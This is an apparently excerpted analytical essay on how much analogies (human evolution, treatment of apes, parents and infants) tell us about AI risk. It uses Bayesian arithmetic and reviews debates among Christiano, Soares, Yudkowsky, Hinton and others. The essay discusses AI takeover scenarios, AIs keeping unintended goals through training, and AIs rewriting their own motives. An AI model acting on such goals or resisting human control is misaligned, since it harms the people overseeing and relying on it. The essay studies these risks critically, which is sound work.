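Earlier findings of this kind have replicated poorly. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) retested the link between power and perspective-taking with students at many universities, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. *Direct and Conceptual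 Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reported mixed results, with an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, so the data are consistent with a modest effect in either direction or none.

Other studies do link power to lower empathy and compassion, and *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, lists many of them. In one study described in *Epidemiology of compassion*, people with little social power felt more compassion as another person's suffering got worse, while people with more power did not. But Guo and Yun also mention studies in which power made people more attentive to others, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that power corrupts. Studies that ask people to remember being in charge, or that compare people with small differences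 in status, also reveal little about how people would behave if nobody could stop them.

### Chickens and orangutans

As a species, humans have power over other animals that the animals can't resist. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many of these spend their lives in crowded sheds. Few people who eat meat want animals to suffer, but they rarely see the sheds, and crowding makes meat cheaper. They often choose differently when asked directly. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces.

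Great apes get more attention. Truly Santika and colleagues estimated in 2022 that governments, charities and companies had spent about $1 billion on orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019. That is about $50 million a year, or a little under a millionth of the world's economic output. But other people cleared the orangutans' forests or shot them, and Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015.

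Apes have also gained some legal protection. New Zealand restricted experiments on great apes in 1999, and the European Union banned nearly all of them in 2010. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015, four years after an expert committee concluded that most such research was unnecessary. In 2016 an Argentine judge ruled that Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo, was a legal person with rights, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary.

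Self-interest explains part of this. Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for a permit to visit mountain gorillas, and chimpanzees gained protection from American laboratories only after scientists had found that research could mostly proceed without them. But nobody profits much from a retired laboratory chimpanzee. Our treatment of apes therefore shows that a dominant species can spend money on a weaker one that gives it little in return, and that such concern can still fail to stop a steep decline in the weaker species' numbers.

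Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for having no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. One reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, and that people have mostly valued timber and farmland above monkeys. Both points are fair, since humans have left most primate species alive, but often in smaller numbers and on land that people didn't want for other purposes.

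### How much kindness would be enough

Christiano, commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), suggested that sparing humanity might take a much smaller share of a very powerful AI's resources than saving orangutans takes of people's. Soares had argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and sunlight for its own ends, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. In Soares's view, developers should aim for an AI that likes having people around, as some people like having horses, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

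Christiano estimated that an AI would increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by about a month. Even a very slight preference for human survival would therefore be enough for it to spare humanity. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than that to help aliens or protect the environment.

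The two men continued the argument in another discussion that year. Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend a little to help weak beings get what they themselves want. He thought humans devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, and asked how they could be so sure when the only smart species anyone has observed devotes at least a million times that share.

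Christiano might have singled out kindness only because humans happen to have it, in which case the complaint that people judge human values by human standards would apply here too. He replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether that AI will be kind, so the question isn't peculiar to humans. The objection would work if he had argued that AI will probably like art because humans do.

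In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares had already given four reasons to think that human kindness depends on accidents of human history:

- Other traits could have done the same job. For example, a reputation for honesty also wins allies.
- Kindness has many adjustable details, such as how long patience lasts and what counts as cheating. Power corrupts people, and something quite different might corrupt an AI.
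- People may feel each other's pain because they use the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others. An AI may work differently.
- An AI that examines its own motives might discard its kindness. If it noticed that it was nice only to people it could see, it might extend the niceness to everyone or drop it altogether.

How much such accidents matter depends on how they combine. Suppose ten independent features of human history each had an even chance of occurring. If kindness needed all ten, its chance of appearing would be 1 in 1,024. If any one were enough, the chance would be 1,023 in 1,024. Christiano thinks the causes add up, so a mind with a different mixture of them would probably still have some kindness. AI systems also have their own causes of kindness, since they learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people well. This makes it hard to justify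 near-certainty that an AI will have no kindness at all, though nobody knows enough about the causes to say how likely kindness is.

Soares's stronger objection is that people may not be kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the book's online supplement, points out that even conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites from nature if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with some concern for people might similarly alter them to suit its other preferences. It might also grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity.

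Christiano answered that most people would stop "helping" a creature that clearly hated what they were doing. That is probably true when the creature can explain what it wants, as humans could to an AI. Dogs are a less reassuring precedent, because people love them and spend a great deal on them, but have also bred them from wolves, which could not object, into shapes that suit people.

By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that a badly aligned AI might keep people and change them rather than kill them, and accepted that the argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely reason was conflict between AI systems, in which a system that paused to protect people might lose. Similarly, when planters compete for land, a slight human preference for orangutans'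 survival has not been enough to protect them.

### The mother and the baby

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should make AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby (Fortune, 2025). According to Entrepreneur, he called a mother and her baby "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He also said he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into a machine. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the mother with a tiger cub, which may eat its owners once it grows up.

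A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, although she is stronger and far more intelligent. But she also straps it into a car seat and takes it to be vaccinated, even when it objects. The baby's influence depends entirely on her concern for it. The example therefore shows that a weaker being can do well under a stronger one that cares about it, but not how to control a mind that has no such concern. People in the baby's position would be safe but no longer in charge, which is what Hinton expects of a benevolent superintelligence.

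TechCentral.ie objects that the comparison is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that mothers should sacrifice themselves. The argument is stronger without those assumptions. Fathers and adoptive parents also look after helpless children, and many adoptive parents share no recent ancestry with the child, so strong care doesn't require pregnancy or close kinship.

Parental care differs from what people would need from AI in other ways. Babies grow up, so parents expect their power to shrink, whereas an AI's advantage over people might keep growing. Parents also put their own children first, and an AI that felt maternal towards one company or country might be ruthless towards everyone else. Parents who mistreat a child also have to answer to neighbours, relatives and courts.

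In October 2026 Hinton asked whether a protective disposition would last in an AI that could rewrite its own code (EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026)). It might, because an AI that cared about people would judge a change to itself by what it already valued, like the people who would refuse to press Pope's pleasure button, and so would want to go on caring. This works best for strong, consistent care, since the AI might see a weak or patchy concern, of the kind Soares describes, as a mistake to correct.

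### No one has had that much power

Humans are witnesses to some kinds of robustness but not to others.

| What care would have to withstand | Nearest human case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ways of doing harm | Killing at a distance | Reluctance weakens but usually survives |
| Power over a helpless dependant | Parents and infants | Usually holds, with support from law and custom |
| Power over a weaker species | Apes and farm animals | Holds for a few animals, at low cost |
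| The ability to rewrite one's own motives | None | Unknown |
| More power than everyone else combined | None | Unknown |

The last row matters most for the hopeful argument, but history contains only cases that partly match it. Stalin's police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, which shows what a ruler with few restraints can do. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, so people can also hand back great power. But both men depended on others to carry out their orders. Rulers are also unrepresentative of humanity, because many of them fought hard for power.

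Humanity as a whole comes closer, since no other species can resist it. But humans disagree, and this has helped chimpanzees, because a minority who cared about them could raise money, campaign and go to court while most people paid little attention. A single dominant AI, or a million copies of one model, might contain no such minority.

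## How much a single case should change a probability

Humans are the only species to have gained control over the other apes, and the only one to have evolved enough intelligence to know about natural selection. Anyone who uses either fact to forecast what AI will do has to decide how much one case should change a probability.

A single case shows that the rate is not zero, but it is consistent with any other rate, even one in a trillion. A case is more likely to turn up if the rate is high, so finding one also gives some support to higher rates.

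### One success in one trial

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given how often it has risen before. He assumed that every possible rate was equally likely before the first observation. After s successes in n independent trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no trials at all, the answer is 1/2. After one success, each possible rate p counts in proportion to how likely it made that success, and the average comes to

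∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. One success and one failure bring the answer back to 1/2.

If the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness counts as one miss in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-in-three chance that the next process of the same kind will also miss its target. Most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption of 50%. Someone who starts at 10%, as if they had already seen one miss and nine hits, would move only to 2/11, or 18%, after the same case.

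The case matters most to people who thought a mismatch might be impossible. Suppose someone gives "never" a 70% chance and spreads the other 30% evenly over all possible rates. They start with a 15% probability of a mismatch, but seeing one rules out "never" and raises their probability of another to 67%. Someone certain of "never" could not learn from the case, because Bayes' theorem can't revise a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving anything a probability of 0 or 1 except logical truths and falsehoods. He would even leave a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples could change his mind.

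Laplace's rule also requires deciding what counts as a trial. Humans gained control over chimpanzees, but chimpanzees never gained control over mice, or elephants over moths. Counting one success and two failures gives a probability of 2/5, and adding a few hundred more pairs of species could bring it close to zero. For human care, each person could count as a trial, which would give billions. But people share nearly all their genes and much of their upbringing, so these trials would be far from independent.

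### Allowing for doubt about relevance

The rule assumes that the next trial is the same kind of process as the earlier ones, but training an AI model is a different process from natural selection. A calculation about AI therefore has to include the chance that the human case is irrelevant.

Suppose training produces unintended goals either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the human case is fully relevant, the mismatch observed there is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

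Now suppose there is only a 20% chance that evolution is relevant, and that an irrelevant case would have looked the same with a probability of 0.9, whatever is true of AI. The chance of seeing the human mismatch is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90 if training usually produces unintended goals, and

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 if it rarely does.

The first hypothesis rises only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.74), or about 55%. The table gives the result for other degrees of relevance.

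| Chance that evolution is relevant | Probability that training usually produces unintended goals |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 0% | 50% |

The result also depends on how surprising the mismatch would be if evolution had nothing to do with AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a reason to think it would not be surprising at all. It argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want a highly abstract goal in every environment, so natural selection's failure to do so is extremely weak evidence about training, which shapes the "brain" directly. If instead the mismatch had only a 10% chance of occurring when evolution was irrelevant, observing it would suggest that evolution was relevant. The probability of the first hypothesis would then rise from the same 20% starting point to 72%.

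Arguments from analogy in other sciences have a similar structure. Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains because light and shadow move across it much as they do across mountains on Earth. According to *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), such similarities support the conclusion mostly through a "bridge" hypothesis that the two cases share underlying causes.

In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) work out the mathematics for a modern example. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint thermal radiation, which astronomers have not detected. But physicists can look for a similar effect in a fluid that flows faster than sound, so that sound waves can't escape. Dardashti and colleagues prove that such an experiment can make it more probable that black holes radiate, provided that the same background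 assumption applies to both systems. They also find that each additional kind of fluid tested adds less support, so even an enormous range of experiments would not settle whether black holes radiate.

The same thing happens in the evolution example. Astronomers might discover a hundred intelligent alien species and find that natural selection had given every one of them goals other than fitness. If evolution is relevant to AI either in all these cases or in none, the probability of the first hypothesis would rise from 54.9% to 55.6%. A good reason to think that evolution and training share a cause would change that probability far more than another hundred species would.

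One case is sometimes enough for a confident generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that scientists can generalize from a single careful experiment if they control the materials well and their background assumptions are secure. For example, a chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one pure sample hardly needs to test more. But human evolution was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows exactly which of its features gave people their goals.

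Counting similarities is a poor way to estimate how relevant a case is. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no proper way to count properties, and that the people arguing choose which ones to list. For example, advocates and critics of the evolution comparison can always find more similarities or differences between natural selection and gradient descent to support their side.

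People may also count the human case twice. They knew about contraception and overeating long before they had opinions about AI, so their estimates may already reflect these facts. The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that an analogy cannot confirm a hypothesis in the strict Bayesian sense, because confirmation requires new evidence. As Dardashti and colleagues explain, he thinks an analogy can only justify giving the hypothesis a non-negligible initial probability. Charles Darwin made a similarly modest claim for his comparison between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals. He wrote in a letter that it made his hypothesis "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and he then tested the hypothesis against a large number of facts.

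### How "can" turns into "will"

Few people would say outright that one case makes an outcome likely. They usually get there through a change of wording.

Humans show that optimization *can* fail to produce a mind that pursues the target. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky writes that optimizing for even a very simple and exact measure "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction." The present tense presents one outcome as a general rule. The word "default" can have the same effect. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes their position as "The default outcome of building a superintelligence is extinction." A default outcome happens unless somebody prevents it, and one case can't establish that. Collier thinks their near-certainty requires a further premise, that AI will leap suddenly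 from subhuman to superhuman ability, and complains that the book barely defends it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on such a leap.

He also describes the human mismatch as what happened in "the only case we know about". That is a good reason to study it, but it can sound like a rate of 100%. Even if the case is fully relevant, Laplace's rule gives only 67%. There is only one case because Yudkowsky counts only outer optimization processes that produced a general intelligence. This leaves out learning within a lifetime, which Pope considers much better evidence. It also left out every AI system that existed in 2022, but there are good reasons to include today's language models, and researchers have found both intended and unintended goals in them.

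Yudkowsky expects the same pattern from optimization "on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'". This is another change of wording, and it groups evolution, which nobody supervised, with AI training, which people do supervise. MacAskill objected that AI developers can look for mistakes and correct them, whereas nobody oversaw evolution. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also points out that developers work in companies that have to sell useful products and obey laws such as the EU's AI Act.

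Supervision can greatly change how likely a model is to keep an unintended goal. Suppose training gives a model such a goal 90% of the time. If developers find and fix four in five of these goals, 18% of models will keep one, compared with 72% if they fix only one in five. Human evolution isn't evidence for either figure over the other, because nobody was supervising it to correct unintended goals.

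Finally, a possibility that nobody has ruled out can become one that critics have to disprove. Yudkowsky tells his readers, "Consider skepticism, if someone is ignoring this one warning", especially if they don't name equally lethal problems that will occur instead. It is fair to expect critics to address the human case, but a critic who explains why it has little relevance has done so, and doesn't need to propose a different catastrophe.

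Optimists can make the same mistakes. The fact that people learn to care about each other doesn't mean that learned minds care by default, and a lack of proof that AI is dangerous isn't proof that it is safe. Kraus finds the case for doom unproven but thinks it is far too early for sceptics to say they have won the argument.

### If people had wanted only to spread their genes

Garfinkel tested the evolution comparison by asking what people would have said if the evidence had been the opposite. Suppose natural selection had produced humans who cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, he suggested, training would produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their own parameters, and such systems would have obvious reasons to behave badly. If that outcome would have been more alarming than the actual one, it seems backwards to treat the actual one as a reason for alarm. He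 admitted that the argument felt a little sophistic and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

Probability theory supports the demand behind it. If an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite observation must lower it. In the example with a 20% chance of relevance, the human mismatch raises the hypothesis that training usually produces unintended goals from 50% to about 55%. Humans who did pursue genetic fitness would have lowered it to about 28%. The chances of these two observations were 82% and 18%, so the average is where it started:

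0.82 × 0.549 + 0.18 × 0.278 = 0.50.

Anyone who finds the mismatch worrying therefore has to say that gene-maximizing humans would have been reassuring. If genetic fitness corresponds to the training objective, such humans would suggest that models come to want what developers train them for. Garfinkel instead matches genes to parameters, and concludes that gene-maximizing humans would have been worrying. Both matches are fairly natural, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

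Garfinkel added a hopeful example. Genes that stop people from setting themselves on fire are more likely to survive, and people do want to avoid being on fire. Perhaps training that punishes violence will likewise produce AI systems that want to avoid violence.

Shah replied that the worry depends on many goals being consistent with the same training, not on what humans turned out to want. In the ancestral environment, creatures that wanted as many descendants as possible would have done well, but so would creatures that wanted to fill the world with their DNA, or just to have a lot of sex with fertile partners. Nobody could have predicted from the selection pressure alone which of these would appear.

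Shah thought the human case provides almost no further evidence to someone who has understood this, mainly because AI developers are trying to solve the problem and evolution wasn't. He saw one use for it, as a counterexample for people who believe that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the one the developers wanted. He wasn't sure whether people who say that evolution makes misalignment probable really believe it or just find it a good way to communicate.

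Garfinkel agreed that the abstract argument was a reason for concern, and objected only to treating human goals as an additional reason. The distinction is useful because many people first learned the argument through the example of human goals. If they raise their estimate once for the argument and again for the example, they count the same thing twice.

### A precedent with a mechanism behind it

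Stronger conclusions have a respectable defence, because a single precedent is still some evidence, and people who dismissed every precedent that differed from the new case would learn nothing from history. Yudkowsky predicted that critics would find reasons why evolution doesn't carry over to gradient descent, such as the small capacity of the genome. He complained that they give great weight to other cases, in which no outer process produced a general intelligence. His complaint has some merit, because critics also choose which cases to compare.

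Besides the precedent, he cites "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". One is that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct an unintended goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training.

If he is right about this mechanism, it operates in natural selection as well as in gradient descent, so the human case is more likely to be relevant. In the worked example, increasing the chance of relevance from 20% to 80% raises the final probability from 55% to 78%.

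The mechanism might support the conclusion even without evolution as evidence. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* made the argument without mentioning evolution, and considered evolution one piece of evidence for it, perhaps the central one, but not an argument in itself.

To get a probability from the mechanism, though, we need to know how strongly training favours some goals over others. Suppose ten goals fit the training equally well. If all ten are equally likely, the intended goal has a 10% chance. If training strongly favours simple goals and the intended one is the simplest, its chance might be 90%. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only experiments on real training methods can show which is closer to the truth.

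Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Those are odds of 199 to 1, so someone who started at even odds would need evidence 199 times as likely if the prediction was right as if it was wrong. In the worked example, the human mismatch multiplies the odds by 9 if it is fully relevant, and by about 1.2 if there is a 20% chance that it is. So nearly all of Yudkowsky's confidence must come from something other than the human case.

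### Counting casualties

Broad comparisons matter less once there is evidence about the specific case. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with two arguments about war. The first is that the next war will probably have fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. This is a sensible first guess, and people can improve it by looking only at modern wars or at conflicts that seem likely to break out. The second argument, which is absurd, is that the Russo-Ukrainian war must have had fewer than a million casualties because most wars do.

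Suppose 95% of wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so the odds that any given war stays below that level are 19 to 1. If the reports from one war are a thousand times as likely in a war above a million as in one below it, the odds become 19 to 1,000, and the chance that this war is below a million falls to about 2%. The reports don't have to be very accurate to have this effect. For the Russo-Ukrainian war, estimates of the killed and wounded on both sides have totalled more than a million since at least 2025.

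The essay concludes that in 2005 a comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess about AI, but that it no longer is. Researchers can now train models by whatever method interests them and see how they behave in unfamiliar conditions. Even poor evidence from such experiments is much better than the comparison.

This is convincing for present models, whose goals researchers can test directly. They can't yet test a much more capable future system, just as nobody has reports from a war that hasn't started. But someone forecasting a war between two countries would learn more from the last war those countries fought than from the average of all wars in history, and present AI models are much more similar to future ones than humans are. The human case adds some independent evidence only about things that present models haven't been through, such as gaining the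 power to remake their surroundings.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and rejects the comparison even as a teaching aid, on the grounds that an analogy too inaccurate to support the conclusion will only give people a false feeling that they understand AI. When a friend challenged the author to come up with a better analogy, the author couldn't, and decided that people should do without one, just as students of rocketry have to accept that objects in space don't move like anything in daily life. This seems too strict, because a teacher can use evolution to show that a trained mind need not want what it was trained for, and then say that it doesn't show how often this happens.

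### Acting on a bare possibility

People sometimes have to act before anyone can estimate a probability. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) examines "mere possibility arguments", which were common in debates about nanotechnology. In the negative version, A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so nobody should do A.

Such arguments can be good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down.

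The warning is persuasive because the visitor gives up almost nothing by listening to it. Hansson contrasts it with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might be toxic after years of use. That is also possible, but the devices might cure diseases better than any existing treatment, so stopping the research could lead to deaths too.

The main difficulty is that anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could lead to a social conflict that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests, and both are useful for AI:

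- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important? AI might wipe out humanity, but it might also save humanity from something else, such as an engineered pandemic. If these were equally plausible and nothing more were known, they would cancel out.
- **Alternative causes.** Could the harm just as easily happen without the action? Hansson gives the example of a "nano divide" between those who have access to nanotechnology and those who don't. Any valuable new technology might create such a divide, so it is a poor argument against nanotechnology in particular. The corresponding complaint about AI has the same weakness. But people can't lose control of the world to AI systems that nobody builds, so that danger passes the test.

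Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities people have already raised, and against picking those that suit one's own opinion. Existence proofs make both errors easier, because a story about gorillas or contraception is memorable, and equally serious dangers without one may get less attention. He also says that information about probabilities, where it exists, should be used instead of bare possibilities.

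An existence proof is stronger than most arguments from mere possibility because it points to something that has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of plausibility that fits it well. Calling a hypothesis plausible in this sense means that it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, but doesn't specify how probable it is.

An existence proof is consistent with both a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people, but decisions about AI depend heavily on which is right. The first amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, more than enough to justify a large research programme, while the second amounts to less than a hundredth of a death.

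A bare possibility of harm can justify modest precautions. Developers can test models for unintended goals, study how they work internally and make sure they can still be switched off. These steps are worth taking partly because they produce the evidence needed to estimate how likely the harm is.

It can't justify very expensive measures by itself. Collier reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that more mainstream AI safety organizations expect such a policy to wreck the global economy. A measure like that is worth its cost only if

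(reduction in the probability of disaster) × (harm of the disaster) > cost of the measure.

Extinction would be so harmful that even a small reduction in its probability could be enough to justify a measure against it. But someone has to estimate that reduction and show that the measure would not raise the risk in some other way. MacAskill, for example, worries that stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up, so that more companies would be racing if development resumed.

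*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. For example, if five independent conditions each have a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only about 90%. MacAskill answered that the book argues for near-certain disaster, not a 10% chance. The same arithmetic also counts against confident pessimism, because a disaster that requires five independent steps, each with a 90% chance, has only a 59% chance of happening.

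MacAskill suggested a risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favoured trying many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow a runaway acceleration of AI research. One participant doubted that a collection of small measures could delay superintelligent AI by decades or make it safe. This disagreement is about which measures work, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the risk.

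In a later conversation on the same page, the person who replied said that MIRI cared far more about some policies than about whether the risk was 20% to 50% or much higher. These policies included close monitoring of computing power and a willingness to slow down or halt AI development. Many precautions would make sense at either level of risk. But even an estimate of 20% requires evidence about how AI systems behave or a well-tested theory of training.
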